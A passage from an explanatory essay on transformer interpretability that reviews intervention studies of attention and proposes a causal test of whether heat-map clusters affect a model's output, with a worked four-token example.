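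A second experiment measured how well models retrieved one fabricated name among three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. The paper presents this as evidence that average attention doesn't affect retrieval, but attention declined less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so that model should do better if average attention does matter. Better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that both models retrieved names more accurately at longer distances, where average attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

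Other interventions have had large effects. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) raised the attention scores of the tokens that small transformers needed for artificial tasks. In one setting, a model that had made almost no progress after 10,000 training steps learned the task in fewer than 1,000. This shows that attending to the right tokens can make learning much easier, but it doesn't show that a trained model's heat map explains a particular answer.

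*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) looked for the layer that carries evidence about hidden causes in the data by running a model on two sequences that implied different causes, then copying one attention layer's output from one run into the other. Copying the output of the layer with sparse attention restored much of the difference between the predictions. Also copying the output of the layer with diffuse attention restored no more. This identifies the layer that matters, but copying a layer's output transfers the effects of the attention weights and the value vectors together, so it doesn't isolate the heat map's contribution.

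### When an altered state is a valid test

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement means the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change the output, within a stated tolerance. Validity means training prepared the model for the state the intervention creates. Without validity, the result may only show how the model responds to something it never encountered in training.

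An analyst can measure a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token and seeing how the output changes. This test is valid for a model trained on masked text, but if a model was trained without the mask token, its output might change because of the unfamiliar token rather than the missing word. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained their own language model, Steerling-8B, with masks throughout.

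The same condition casts doubt on the permutation tests of 2019 and strengthens Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to swapping weights by hand. If permuting the weights changes the output, the cause may be the unfamiliar combination of weights and vectors, and even if the output stays the same, the original weights may still have mattered in the states the model normally computes.

Validity is a matter of degree, however. A permuted row still gives a weighted average of real value vectors, so the result may resemble those computed in training. Some models are trained with dropout on their attention weights, which randomly sets some to zero. Setting a few attention weights to zero in such a model is more defensible than permuting all of them.

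An analyst could also make an intervention valid by training the model with it, for instance by permuting the attention weights on some training examples. But this might teach the model to rely less on attention, so the test would no longer describe the original model.

### A causal test for clusters

The same approach can test whether a model uses the clusters in its heat map. An analyst can block attention between the supposed clusters by setting the scores between them to −∞ before softmax, or equalise attention within each cluster by giving all its members the same weight while keeping the cluster's total unchanged. As a control, the analyst does the same with random groups of equal size and compares the changes in the output.

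The table applies both interventions to the row for "frog" in the four-token example. In one case, the animal words have a value of 1 and the mathematical words 0. In the other, all values are 1. The random pairs are "frog" with "algebra" and "toad" with "calculus".

| Change to attention | Output, values differ by topic | Output, all values are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1 |
| Equalise within topics | 0.88 | 1 |
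| Equalise within random pairs | 0.50 | 1 |
| Block between topics | 1 | 1 |
| Block between random pairs | 0.88 | 1 |

Equalising the attention weights mixes the topics, which changes the output a great deal when the values differ by topic but not at all when every value is 1. In the second case, the groups shown in the head's map have no effect on its output.

Blocking attention is harder to interpret. Blocking it between random pairs leaves the output at 0.88 because "frog" can still attend to one word from each topic in the original proportions. Blocking it between the real topics has a larger effect because it removes the mathematical words' small contribution. A large effect from blocking attention between clusters therefore wouldn't show that the clusters are irrelevant, although a small effect would show that the model needs little exchange between them.

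Random groups of equal size aren't a sufficient control, because the weights within a real square are already similar. Equalising them changes the map less than equalising the weights within random groups does, and in the example it changes nothing. A fairer comparison changes the weights by the same amount in both cases. Moving 0.3 of the attention from "toad" to "frog" leaves the output at 0.88, while moving 0.3 from "toad" to "algebra" lowers it to 0.58.

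The random groups should also match the clusters in position, because nearby tokens may matter more regardless of topic. *VAttnPO* (2026) used this kind of control on models that reason about images. It blocked attention to the reasoning tokens that had attended most to the relevant part of the image, then separately blocked the same number of random or position-matched tokens. Blocking the selected tokens changed the probability of the original answer clearly more than blocking either the random or the position-matched tokens.

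The analyst should leave attention to any sink unchanged and repeat the test across several heads and layers, since other heads may carry the same information. To meet the validity condition, the analyst could also train the model on some examples with attention blocked or equalised within random groups.

No published study appears to have tested clusters from a heat map in this way. The nearest case is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which made attention uniform in every head of small transformers and measured whether they still followed a nesting rule on unfamiliar inputs. Models with heads that detected violations of the rule followed it less often after this change. Replacing each head's attention with its average over the test set had the same effect. Both interventions changed whole attention patterns, so they couldn't show whether the models depended on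 particular groups of tokens.
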